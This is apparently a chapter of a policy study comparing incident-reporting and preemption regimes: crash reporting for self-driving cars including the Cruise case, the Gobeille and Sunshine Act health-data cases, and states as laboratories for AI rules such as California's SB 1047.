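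The problem persisted after the TREAD Act, as a case over Goodyear tires showed. Goodyear made the G159 tire from 1996 to 2003 and sold it for motor homes, where some of the tires failed. By January 2017, a plaintiffs' lawyer had forced the company to disclose 41 lawsuits and an estimated 98 deaths and injuries, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Is Goodyear Headed for NHTSA Sanctions?*. Court orders and settlements kept the data sealed until an Arizona judge ordered its release, finding "a substantial potential risk to public health or safety", as quoted in Fortune's *Faulty Goodyear Tires May Have Caused Scores of Deaths and Injuries* (2018).

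NHTSA opened an investigation in December 2017, about 14 years after Goodyear stopped making the tire. The agency said federal law had not required Goodyear to report many of the claims, according to European Rubber Journal's *NHTSA investigating alleged Goodyear tire failures* (2018). The lawsuits had uncovered a danger that the reporting rules missed, but the protective orders kept it from the regulator. An AI law could prevent this by requiring developers to report every injury claim and barring any settlement or protective order that keeps safety evidence from regulators.

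## Crash reports for self-driving cars

Companies that run self-driving cars in California have to report crashes to both the state and federal governments. California began collecting reports in 2014, when the cars were still experimental, and NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, began collecting them nationwide in 2021. The federal safety act of 1966 has not stopped California from running its own system. A bill in Congress would end much of the overlap, and a 2023 crash in San Francisco gives some idea of how useful that overlap is.

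### What NHTSA and California collect

NHTSA collects crash reports through a Standing General Order, a continuing demand for information from named companies. The first version, issued in June 2021, gave those companies one day to report serious crashes, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021). The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, and "Level 2" systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays alert. The order covers a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

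California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) long required two reports from companies testing automated cars. One described each collision, and the other listed "disengagements", the occasions when a car's automated mode switched off or its test driver took over. The table shows these reports as they were before California adopted new rules in April 2026.

| Disclosure question | Federal order since June 2025 | California collision reports | California disengagement reports |
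|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | Companies that NHTSA has served with the order | Companies with a state testing permit | Companies with a state testing permit |
| What triggers a report? | A crash with the system on shortly before or during it | Any crash causing damage, injury or death | Automated mode ending during a test |
| How soon? | Five days if serious, otherwise by the 15th of the next month | Ten days | Once a year |
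| In what detail? | Vehicle, injuries, damage, movement before the crash, narrative | Vehicle, injuries, damage, driving mode, narrative | Date, cause, who ended automated mode, miles driven |
| Who may see it? | Anyone, apart from three fields | Anyone | Anyone |
| Who can enforce the duty? | NHTSA and the Justice Department | The DMV | The DMV |

The federal deadline starts when a company receives "notice" of a crash, which NHTSA defines to include a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, whether or not the company has checked the facts. A carmaker therefore can't postpone its report by investigating slowly, as an AI developer might under SB 53. The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

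Manufacturers can ask NHTSA to keep three fields in a crash report confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was in conditions it was designed to handle, and the narrative. NHTSA publishes the rest, reasoning that similar information is widely available from police and public crash databases. But only the narrative explains what happened, and for years Tesla marked its narratives confidential. California posted its collision forms, including each company's account of the crash.

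The 2025 amendment loosened the order. It replaced the one-day deadline with five days, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) noted. A Level 2 crash no longer has to be reported if its only serious consequence is that a vehicle needs a tow. Some minor crashes are also exempt if the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000. Another change probably improved the data. Previously a carmaker, a software supplier and an operator might each have to report the same crash, but now one report is enough unless another company has materially different information. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* mentions earlier speculation that the new administration would repeal the order. The order survived, but the amendment shows how easily an agency can shrink a reporting duty that rests on its own order. NHTSA has planned a rule to make the duty permanent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA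 to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*.

### Crashes that only one government hears about

If a test driver in San Francisco turned off the automated mode, drove for five minutes and scraped a parked car, the older state rules required the company to report the crash to California. The company did not have to tell NHTSA, because the system had been off for too long. After the 2025 amendment, the company again had to report only to California if a human driver backed into a stationary test car and did $600 of damage.

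Far more crashes appear only in the federal data, including crashes in other states and crashes of cars using Tesla's Autopilot, which California does not regulate as autonomous vehicles. California's older collision rule also applied only to testing, so companies did not have to file collision reports under that rule for cars in commercial service under a deployment permit. As a result, the state's data were weakest for the cars that carried the most paying passengers.

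Neither form was designed for a car that causes problems without hitting anything. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the city took its complaints about Waymo to Washington in July 2026, after Fourth of July traffic jams and malfunctions during a power outage. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine can do serious harm, but the federal order requires a report only if there is a crash.

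### What Cruise told officials in October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

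Cruise began briefing officials the next day. It planned to play them the video without explaining it. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video clearly. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. Cruise also left the dragging out of the written report it filed with NHTSA under the standing order.

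The DMV said Cruise had shown it footage only up to the car's first stop, but Cruise disputed this. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, which the DMV's suspension order does not name. It asked Cruise for the rest of the footage and received it on October 13. The state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, complained that Cruise had taken 15 days to give it a full account.

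Each authority then used different powers:

| Authority | What it did |
|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, citing the danger to the public and misrepresented safety information |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Approved a $112,500 settlement in 2024 |
| NHTSA | Opened an investigation in October 2023 and imposed a $1.5 million penalty in 2024 for incomplete reports |
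| Justice Department | Secured an admission in November 2024 that Cruise had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and a $500,000 fine |

Cruise paused all its driverless cars two days after the DMV's suspension and recalled 950 of them in November 2023. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Whether one regulator would have learned as much

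The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, so it would probably have found out later if it had been the only regulator. It might still have heard from the firefighters who freed the woman, or through a lawsuit. But those routes are slower, and the DMV would have had less reason to suspect that Cruise's account was incomplete.

NHTSA working alone might have learned the same facts, because it could demand video and investigate a defect. But it could not have acted in the same way, because its main remedy is a recall, and Cruise's recall came two weeks after the DMV had suspended the permits. The standing order had the advantage of requiring a written report. Prosecutors could compare that report with what Cruise's employees knew, whereas what an official saw on a bad video call is open to dispute.

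Cruise left the same fact out of its accounts to both regulators, so having two did not make it more candid. The overlap still helped because the agencies could exchange information and each could demand the evidence. If California's only source had been a copy of the federal report, that copy would have had the same omission.

### What researchers have learned from the reports

Studies that use these reports have reached very different conclusions, mostly because the reports count crashes better than they measure exposure. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee et al., 2018) analyzed California reports from 12 companies, covering about 1.1 million miles, 5,328 disengagements and 42 crashes. It estimated that human drivers were between 15 and 4,000 times less likely to crash over the same distance, a range wide enough to call for caution. California's test companies had to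 report every collision, however minor, including those in which another driver hit the test car, whereas ordinary drivers often don't report minor crashes to anyone.

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared about 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven ones in similar conditions. Automated vehicles had a lower estimated crash risk in most situations, but their risk was about five times as high as that of human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk and about twice as high in turns. The study had no count of safe trips, so it is better evidence of the circumstances in which automated cars crash than of how often they crash.

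Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles and found that the driverless cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The crash counts came from reports filed under the federal order. The order does not require companies to report total miles driven, so Waymo, which also employed the researchers, supplied that figure. The size of the result makes a benefit hard to dismiss, and outsiders can check the crash reports. But they cannot do the same calculation for a company that keeps its mileage private.

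Disengagement reports did include mileage, so reporters used them to rank companies by miles driven per disengagement. The rankings meant very little because the figures depended on which disengagements each company counted. Apple, for example, initially counted every disengagement and reported about one per mile. Midway through 2018, it started counting only those it considered important, and its figure changed to about one every 2,000 miles.

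Companies also tested on different routes, and one testing on empty suburban roads would have fewer disengagements than one testing downtown, even with worse software. Cautious test drivers hurt their company's ranking, because each time they took over at the first sign of doubt, they added to its count. The measure also became less informative as the technology improved, because a car with no test driver has nobody to take over.

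### California's new rules

California's DMV dropped disengagement reports in rules it proposed in April 2025 and announced as final on April 28, 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). According to the department's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the old reports covered precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The department had objected to overreporting in an earlier document, *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*.

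Test companies now report a takeover only if a malfunction prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving. If a test driver takes the wheel because a delivery van looks likely to pull out, and the software is working normally, the company no longer has to report it as a disengagement, as it did under the old rules. If a sensor fails and the driver takes over, the company must report it. Companies have some discretion over what counts as a malfunction, but the data should contain far less noise.

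The state also asked for data it had not collected before. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* lists system failures, immobilized vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles traveled. Hard braking is a reasonable proxy for near misses, and reports of immobilized cars address San Francisco's complaint. The mileage lets researchers calculate how often these events happen per mile. California had learned over a decade that its first measure was poor, and it could make these changes without waiting for NHTSA because no federal law prevented it.

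The DMV also gained better ways to follow up. Since July 1, 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when an automated car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. The department can also demand information about a vehicle's risky behavior. If the answer is worrying, it can limit a company's fleet size, speed or area of operation instead of suspending the permit.

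### What the SELF DRIVE Act would change

The main federal bill on self-driving cars is the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, which Republican Bob Latta of Ohio introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in February. It is the third version, after those of 2017 and 2021, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A related Senate bill cleared its committee unanimously in 2017, but concern then grew about its broad preemption language, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*.

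The 2026 bill would require a maker to write a "safety case", a documented argument that its automated car poses no unreasonable risk. NHTSA could ask to see it but would not have to approve it before the car went on sale. Once the maker had a safety case, no state could prohibit the sale or introduction of the car "in whole or in part".

That clause would put state performance rules at risk. If California refused to let a car into the state until it passed a braking test, the maker could argue this was a partial ban. A rule about where and when cars may operate is harder to classify. The clause lists manufacturing, selling and importing but not operating, and the bill preserves state traffic law, vehicle registration and congestion management. On the other hand, a robotaxi company has little use for a car it isn't allowed to operate. A court would have to decide whether California could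 still suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise.

The reporting clause is clearer and would bar states from requiring makers to report "information about a covered crash". The bill's list of covered crashes includes deaths, injuries needing hospital treatment, airbag deployments, tows and collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. The list has no "or", so a literal reader could argue that a crash must involve all of these, but Congress is very unlikely to have meant that. Makers would report to a federal repository that state transportation agencies could consult.

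| Event in California | Reporting under current rules | Reporting under the SELF DRIVE Act |
|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi hits a pedestrian | NHTSA and the DMV | NHTSA; the DMV can look in the repository |
| A robotaxi dents another car, with no injury or tow | NHTSA and the DMV | The DMV only, if California keeps its rule |
| A robotaxi stalls and blocks a street | The DMV | The DMV |
| A company's total mileage | The DMV | NHTSA for five years; the DMV |

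The mileage requirement would improve disclosure nationwide, but most of the other changes would reduce it. A maker would have 30 days from the crash or ten days from learning of it, whichever came later, to report a crash. A maker that learned of a crash on the day it happened, March 1, would have to report it by March 31, compared with March 6 under the current order. The discussion draft had allowed only 20 days from the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs*. The repository would be public, but the bill does not include NHTSA's current limit on confidentiality claims, which allows them for only three fields. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, objected that the draft required less crash reporting than NHTSA already did and let manufacturers hide details.

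The reporting clause could also interfere with investigations. When the DMV learned that Cruise's car had moved after its first stop, it asked for the missing footage. Under the bill, a company could argue that a binding demand for such footage was a state requirement to report information about a covered crash. California might still get the footage through the police or a voluntary handover. The bill also lets a state enforce a law "identical" to the federal reporting rule. This might let California punish a false report to NHTSA, but it is unclear whether California could also require its own copy of the report.

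A savings clause much like the one in the 1966 act would preserve injury suits, but as under that act, a court could still find that a suit conflicts with a federal objective.

### The case for one system and the states' reply

Companies want a single national framework, and Farrah (2026), in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, asked the Senate Commerce Committee for one on behalf of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz*, Senator Ted Cruz argues that self-driving cars could save thousands of American lives and that Congress has failed to set clear rules for them. If Cruz is right about the lives, a reporting system that delays deployment would also allow injuries that the cars could have prevented.

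As with AI incidents, the narrower arguments for a single reporting system support a common form more than a ban on state reports. Filing two forms about one crash wastes time, and a company operating in 20 states could face 20 definitions of a collision. Common definitions and a national database would also help, as the Cobalt complaints showed.

State and local officials reply that they have to deal with the cars on their streets. The National Governors Association warned that the bill would create a "safety vacuum", according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*. Insurance Journal's *Safety, State Involvement Should Be Central to AV Regulation, Says Trades* (2026) reported that insurers' associations also asked senators to keep states involved. The insurers' view is useful here because they have to price crash risk and have no obvious interest in extra paperwork.

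Some members of Congress would expand the federal duty instead. Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) says his AV Safety Data Act would require NHTSA to collect data on mileage, injuries and unplanned stoppages. Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would set national standards to keep automated cars out of the way of first responders (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026).

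### Where the federal bills stood in December 2026

A House subcommittee advanced the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 on February 10 (FastDemocracy, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had sponsored it with Latta, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it, but predicted that Congress would eventually agree on a bipartisan framework (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). The full committee had not reached a consensus by June. The bill's September 30, 2026 deadline for a final rule on the repository has passed.

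Legislation on automated trucks made more progress. In May, a different House committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a transportation funding bill. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, explain that the bill would turn the standing order's reporting duty into a formal requirement and require a study of whether that duty is adequate. It would also confirm that existing federal preemption of state truck safety laws applies to automated trucks. The full House never voted on the bill. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought a vote was unlikely before the new Congress, although the Democrat in line to chair the committee wanted to start from the same text. Obando (2026), in *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*, reports that Congress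 had extended existing transportation programs to December 11.

Both reporting systems therefore remained in force in early December 2026, and the federal order runs until April 2028 unless NHTSA changes it. In September, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced plans for the first federal standards on how competently automated cars must drive (*Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*). Under the 1966 act, those standards could override some state rules on driving performance without a new law from Congress, but California would probably keep its reporting requirements.

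## Two health-care reporting laws, preempted with opposite results

In two health-care cases, federal law overrode state reporting requirements that were already in force. A 2016 Supreme Court ruling stopped states from requiring many employers' health plans to send them records, and the states' databases shrank. A 2010 federal law displaced state laws that made drug companies disclose their payments to doctors, but it created a national public database that covers far more than those laws did. Neither case involves incidents, but unlike the failed data breach bills, both allow a comparison of disclosure before and after preemption.

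### How Vermont lost the right to employers' records

In 2005 Vermont set up a database of the medical claims that insurers and other payers handle for the state's residents. Officials use such databases to compare prices and find waste. Minnesota, for example, concluded from its data that two-thirds of emergency-room visits could have been handled just as well, and more efficiently, outside a hospital.

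Liberty Mutual, an insurance company, covered its own employees through a self-insured plan, paying their medical bills itself instead of buying insurance. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts processed the claims. The plan covered more than 80,000 people nationwide but only 137 in Vermont, too few for the state to require the plan itself to report. But Blue Cross handled claims for thousands of Vermonters and had to report on all of them. In 2011 Vermont subpoenaed the claims files from Blue Cross and threatened fines of up to $2,000 a day. Liberty Mutual told Blue Cross not to hand over its employees' records and then sued.

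The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on employee benefits, overrides state laws that "relate to any employee benefit plan". Almost any law relates to a benefit plan in some way, so the Supreme Court has narrowed the phrase. Under its reading, ERISA overrides a state law that singles out such plans, governs a central matter of plan administration, or interferes with nationally uniform administration. In *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Co.* (2016, available from FindLaw), six justices held that Vermont's law did the second and third when applied to ERISA plans.

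Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion said that ERISA already makes plans keep records and file financial reports with the Labor Department, so reporting is a central part of running a plan. Kennedy did not think it mattered that Vermont wanted the data for a different purpose, or that Liberty Mutual had not shown that reporting cost it anything. The Source Blog's *Court Rules 6-2 in Gobeille* quotes his warning that even parallel rules from several states could create wasteful costs. Justice Stephen Breyer added that self-insured plans covered 93 million Americans and could face 50 or more sets of requirements. He thought states could still get the data they needed, because the Labor Department could require it or authorize a state to collect it.

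Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, answered in dissent that the federal and state reports had little in common. The federal form required a plan's total claims payments for the year, while Vermont collected data on each treatment and its price and nothing about the plan's finances. Blue Cross already held the records and had been sending them to the state, so Ginsburg wanted Liberty Mutual to prove that reporting was a burden. She also called it "unsettling" to leave the states dependent on "a federal agency's grace".

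Ginsburg had the better argument about the burden on Liberty Mutual. Breyer's concern about 50 different formats is more serious, but a common format could have addressed it without ending the duty to report. The dissent was also right to worry about relying on the Labor Department. Kennedy noted that the department could exempt plans from federal reporting and might be able to collect data like Vermont's. It had already granted exemptions to self-insured health plans, but it had not collected such data.

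### What the databases lost

Suppose two Vermont residents have the same knee operation at the same hospital, and both carry Blue Cross cards, but one's employer buys insurance and the other's self-insures. Since *Gobeille*, the state can demand the record of the first patient's operation but not the second's.

Most people with coverage through work are in self-insured plans, like the second neighbor. *The History, Promise and Challenges of State All Payer Claims Databases* (Carman, Dworsky and colleagues, 2021), a RAND report for the federal health department, puts the number at about 105 million of 157 million, or 67 percent. ERISA governs most of these plans but does not apply to those for state and local government employees.

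The Incidental Economist's *The Supreme Court's Wrongheaded Decision in Gobeille*, a blog post written days after the ruling, predicted that the databases would lose about two-thirds of the data they had hoped for. The losses measured so far are smaller but still large. In Massachusetts, the number of commercially insured people in the database fell by 38 percent. Vermont had told the Court that employers' self-insured plans supplied about 20 percent of its database. Much of the rest came from Medicare, Medicaid and ordinary insurers, which the ruling did not affect. The Oregon Health Authority's *APAC and Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* lists the plans that still had to report to Oregon's database, including insured employer plans and self-insured plans outside ERISA.

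The missing people also differed from those who remained. Massachusetts lost the most people in suburban areas, and the share of white residents in its data fell. Before the ruling, researchers could match 95 percent of the people who died of opioid overdoses in the state to their insurance records, but by 2021 they could match fewer than 80 percent. An official relying on the database alone would also have overestimated how fast the epidemic was worsening. The monthly rate of fatal overdoses appeared to rise faster in the database than in official death statistics, by about 0.55 deaths per 100,000 people, which suggests that the people who dropped out were less likely to die of an overdose than those who stayed.

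Nobody has a reliable national count of how many employers kept reporting voluntarily, and few states publish participation figures. Carman and colleagues wrote that in some states the databases may receive records for as few as 25 percent of people in self-insured plans.

### Why voluntary reporting did not fill the gap

Before the ruling, claims administrators such as Blue Cross sent states all their commercial records together. Afterward they had to identify which records belonged to ERISA plans and remove those of any employer that did not want to take part, according to the State All Payer Claims Databases Advisory Committee's *Report with Recommendations Under Section 735* (2021). This added work for the administrators, although the ruling was meant to spare plans extra paperwork.

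Business representatives disagreed about why plans were leaving. In April 2016, CQ Roll Call reporter Mershon described one theory that employers were protecting their rights under ERISA. Wojcik thought the self-funded plans more likely wanted to avoid the cost of reporting. The committee later found it unclear how far employers were making the decision themselves. Many relied on their claims administrators, some of which had reasons to keep the data private. Those administrators could sell tools for analyzing it, and they worried that the databases would reveal the prices they had negotiated with hospitals. Some charged employers high fees for submitting records or raised unfounded legal concerns.

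Staying out also takes no effort. In Colorado, an employer's records are left out unless it sends in a form, which the database's operator passes on to the claims administrator, and then completes further paperwork, as CIVHC's *Self-Insured Claims in the CO APCD* explains. Employers that have never heard of the database are therefore left out by default.

Congress tried to make voluntary reporting easier. A December 2020 law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Title 29 — Labor*, gave the Labor Department one year to set a standard format. The advisory committee created by the law recommended a common layout that states, insurers and data organizations had begun developing in 2016, along with a standard form for joining. A common layout addresses Breyer's main worry, that a plan operating in 20 states would have to prepare 20 different files, but it doesn't give an administrator a reason to send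 the file.

The Advisory Committee had considerable doubts that voluntary reporting would work. It suggested a target of collecting data on 80 percent of insured people within three years. If the databases missed the target, the department could seek a mandatory national rule or collect the data itself and pass it to the states. Members also discussed including every plan unless its employer opted out. They generally agreed that this would bring in more data, but some feared it would not survive a legal challenge.

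The 2020 law also authorized grants to help states build and improve their databases, but they were still unfunded in June 2022, according to ASPE's *Linking State Health Care Data to Inform Policymaking* (2022), a federal health department report. The federal effort produced a better plan for standardizing the data, but with so few participation figures, it is hard to tell whether it led any employers to resume reporting.

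*All-Payer Claims Databases* (Freedman, Green and Landon, 2016) suggested that *Gobeille* might, paradoxically, improve the databases' prospects. They did spread, from 18 states in 2016 by Ginsburg's count to 25 in 2022 by ASPE's, though ASPE's figure includes databases that rely on voluntary reports. But new databases have the same gap unless employers choose to fill it.

### Payments to doctors before the federal act

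Drug companies pay doctors to give talks, advise on products and run studies, and they buy them meals. These payments may influence what doctors prescribe, so several states made companies disclose them. Minnesota passed the first such law in 1993. By 2010 Vermont, Maine, West Virginia, Massachusetts and the District of Columbia had disclosure laws too.

Patients learned very little from most of these laws. As late as 2007, only Minnesota and Vermont let the public see individual payments. Vermont allowed companies to label payments as trade secrets, and they did so for 61 percent of the payments they reported in the two years to June 2004. Three-quarters of the payments Vermont released lacked the information needed to identify the recipient. Minnesota's forms were open to the public, but researchers had to copy them and build their own database before they could add up the payments.

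Massachusetts did much better. Its 2008 law covered sales and marketing payments of $50 or more, and from 2010 the state published the data in a searchable online database. A fair comparison with the federal law has to include Massachusetts, because almost any replacement would look good next to the weakest state laws.

### What the Physician Payments Sunshine Act replaced

Congress passed the Physician Payments Sunshine Act in March 2010 as part of the Affordable Care Act. Drug makers facing a growing number of state laws had come to support a federal one, and Eli Lilly endorsed an early version in 2008. The table compares the federal database at its launch with the Massachusetts rule.

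| Disclosure question | Massachusetts rule | Federal database at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | Makers of drugs and medical devices that market in the state | Makers of drugs, devices and medical supplies that federal health programs cover |
| What triggers a report? | A sales or marketing payment of $50 or more to a doctor, nurse, pharmacist, hospital or other health-care provider | A payment of about $10 or more to a doctor or teaching hospital, or smaller ones that pass about $100 in a year |
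| How soon? | Once a year | Once a year |
| In what detail? | Recipient, amount and purpose | Recipient, amount, date, purpose and related product |
| Who may see it? | Anyone, online | Anyone, online |
| Who can enforce the duty? | The state | The federal health department |

Suppose a drug company buys a Boston doctor a $45 lunch and also pays the doctor $2,000 to give a talk. Under the Massachusetts rule, the public would have learned about the talk but not the lunch. The federal database lists both. If the doctor practiced in Texas, which had no disclosure law, patients could not have learned about either payment from the state. Federal law also covers research funding, which Massachusetts had left out.

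The federal law was weaker in one respect, the range of professions it covered. Massachusetts had included nurses and pharmacists, but the federal database was limited at first to doctors, dentists, a few similar professions and teaching hospitals.

Minnesota's reports for 2002 through 2004 showed about $31 million in payments. The first federal release covered only five months of 2013 but listed 4.4 million payments worth nearly $3.5 billion to about 546,000 doctors and 1,360 teaching hospitals. The totals are not directly comparable because the federal one covers the whole country and includes doctors' ownership stakes in the companies. Even so, most of the payments were in places where no state had required disclosure.

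The first release had serious flaws. The health department withheld recipients' names in about 40 percent of the records because it could not match them reliably, though it later restored many of the names. Companies can also delay publication of some research payments for up to four years to protect products still in development.

Researchers have since used the database to look for national patterns, which they could not have done with only Minnesota's and Vermont's records. *Association of Pharmaceutical Industry Marketing of Opioid Products With Mortality* compared the payments doctors received from drug companies with overdose deaths in counties across the country. Counties with more opioid marketing later had more deaths from prescription opioids. This does not prove that the marketing caused the deaths, since companies may have aimed it at places where doctors already prescribed heavily.

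### What states could still demand

The Sunshine Act overrides a state reporting duty only where the state requires a covered company to report the same type of information about a payment that federal law already covers. States can still make covered companies report gifts that the act leaves out, such as free drug samples, but not payments below the federal threshold. They can also require reports of payments to people the act does not cover, and reports from companies it does not cover. Government agencies can still collect information for public health or oversight, and courts can still order companies to produce payment records.

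Vermont used this freedom to keep collecting reports about free samples, and Connecticut used it in 2014 to pass a law on payments to nurses who practice independently. In 2018 Congress added nurse practitioners, physician assistants and several other professions to the federal database, starting with payments made in 2021. States lost the power to require the same reports about those professions when the federal duty began, so the change did not have to leave a gap in reporting.

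Unlike the July 2026 FRONTIER Act, then, the Sunshine Act overrides duplicate reports without banning the rest.

### The cost of the four-year wait

Patients had to wait four and a half years for the federal data. The act required the health department to set up reporting procedures by October 2011 and publish the first payments by September 30, 2013. The department finished its rule 16 months late, in February 2013, and companies began recording payments that August. The database opened on September 30, 2014.

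Congress had not tied the end of state reporting to the start of federal reporting. The preemption clause applied to payments that doctors received from January 1, 2012, 19 months before companies had to record anything for the federal database. A state could argue that the clause had no effect until the federal duty began, but the text gave companies a reason to dispute that. If the companies were right, no government could require them to report payments from those 19 months.

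During the wait, several drug companies posted lists of their payments, some because they had agreed to in legal settlements. Starting in 2010, the news organization ProPublica combined the lists into a searchable database. The lists covered only some companies, though, and used different formats.

The missing years are hard to replace. Opioid prescribing in the United States peaked in 2012, a year before the federal records begin, so researchers can use the database to study how companies marketed opioids while prescribing was falling, but not while it was rising. The delay also left researchers without a baseline, because doctors who knew that their patients would soon be able to look them up may have turned down payments before August 2013, and researchers cannot tell from the federal data whether they did.

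### A federal duty or only a federal power

In both cases, states kept authority over what federal law did not preempt, so that alone cannot explain the different results. Vermont can still require reports from insurers, just as it can require reports of free samples. The Department of Labor's *Annual Report on Self-Insured Group Health Plans* (2025) confirms that states have jurisdiction over insurers that cover employer plans. But records from insured plans cannot replace the missing records from self-insured plans.

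The most important difference is that the Sunshine Act created a federal replacement for the state reporting it preempted. Companies had to report, and the health department had to publish what they sent. When the department ran late, the public could see that it had missed a deadline. Under ERISA, the Labor Department had at most a power to collect claims data, which it could leave unused indefinitely. Breyer suggested that states ask the department for help, but they had no way to make it act.

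The federal replacement was also about as broad as the ban on state reporting. ERISA's clause, by contrast, overrides state laws that interfere with running benefit plans uniformly, even when no federal agency collects the information the state wants. The July FRONTIER Act falls between the two health laws because it imposes a federal reporting duty but a wider ban on state reports.

Much of what patients gained from the Sunshine Act came from publishing the payment data. The comparison with *Gobeille* is less useful here, because a government can publish a doctor's speaking fee but not a patient's medical history, so a national claims database would never have been open in the same way. AI incident reports fall somewhere between the two, but the July FRONTIER Act would not give the public anything like the payments database.

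Two cases cannot show how much each of these features contributed, particularly because Congress wrote the two laws in different circumstances. In 2010, Congress could see what the states were already collecting and decide which parts to replace. It passed ERISA about two decades before Maryland created the first state claims database, so it could not have considered what the states would lose.

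## States as laboratories for AI rules

Many disclosure rules began in a single state, and preemption would do more harm if other governments often learn from them. The idea that states can test policies for others is usually traced to Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required anyone opening an ice business to show that the area needed one. Brandeis would have let Oklahoma try the law because "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory" without putting the rest of the country at risk.

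A state law works as an experiment only if it differs from the rules elsewhere, someone measures its effects, and lawmakers in other places act on the results. State AI laws have so far done poorly on all three, though California has begun to learn from its own mistakes.

### Whether states learn from one another

Susan Rose-Ackerman argued in *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980) that state politicians have weak incentives to innovate. A governor who tries something new takes the blame if it fails, while other governors can copy a success without taking the same risk. Politicians who want to be reelected will often wait for another state to go first.

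*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015), by Steven Callander and Bård Harstad, describes a subtler problem. In its mathematical model, states choose both whether to experiment and which policy to test. If one state tests a policy that its neighbor would also like, the neighbor can skip its own experiment and wait for the results. To discourage this, each state tests a policy further from its neighbor's preferences than it otherwise would, which makes the results less useful to both. The paper's remedy is to let the states experiment first and have the central government harmonize policy afterward. A state that wants its policy adopted nationally then has a reason to test something other states could accept.

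In *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy* (2022), Charles Tyler and Heather Gerken doubt that states are running the experiments, arguing that national networks of interest groups, donors and policy organizations develop many of the ideas that state legislatures pass. Similar laws in ten states may therefore reflect a single network's plan instead of independent judgments.

Some states, however, do learn. Craig Volden's *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006) studied the Children's Health Insurance Program, which Congress created in 1997 to help states insure children in low-income families. States had a lot of freedom in designing their programs. Volden paired each state with every other state for each year from 1998 to 2001 and checked whether the first had changed its program to resemble the second's. States were more likely to copy states that had succeeded in insuring more poor children.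 The study can't rule out every other explanation, but it is much better evidence of learning than a map showing that a policy spread.

Conditions for learning were unusually good in that case, and AI incident reporting has none of them. Officials agreed on what success meant and could measure it. Each state's program covered its own children, so researchers could compare the results. Federal money also made experimenting less risky.

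### How SB 1047 became three similar laws

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener, in 2024. It would have required developers to get yearly outside audits and be able to shut a model down. They would also have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the attorney general. An incident, such as a model acting without a user's request, would have counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

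Eight California members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, writing in his veto message that AI regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science", as quoted in the R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction*. He then convened a group of experts, who drew on empirical research, historical cases and simulations in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

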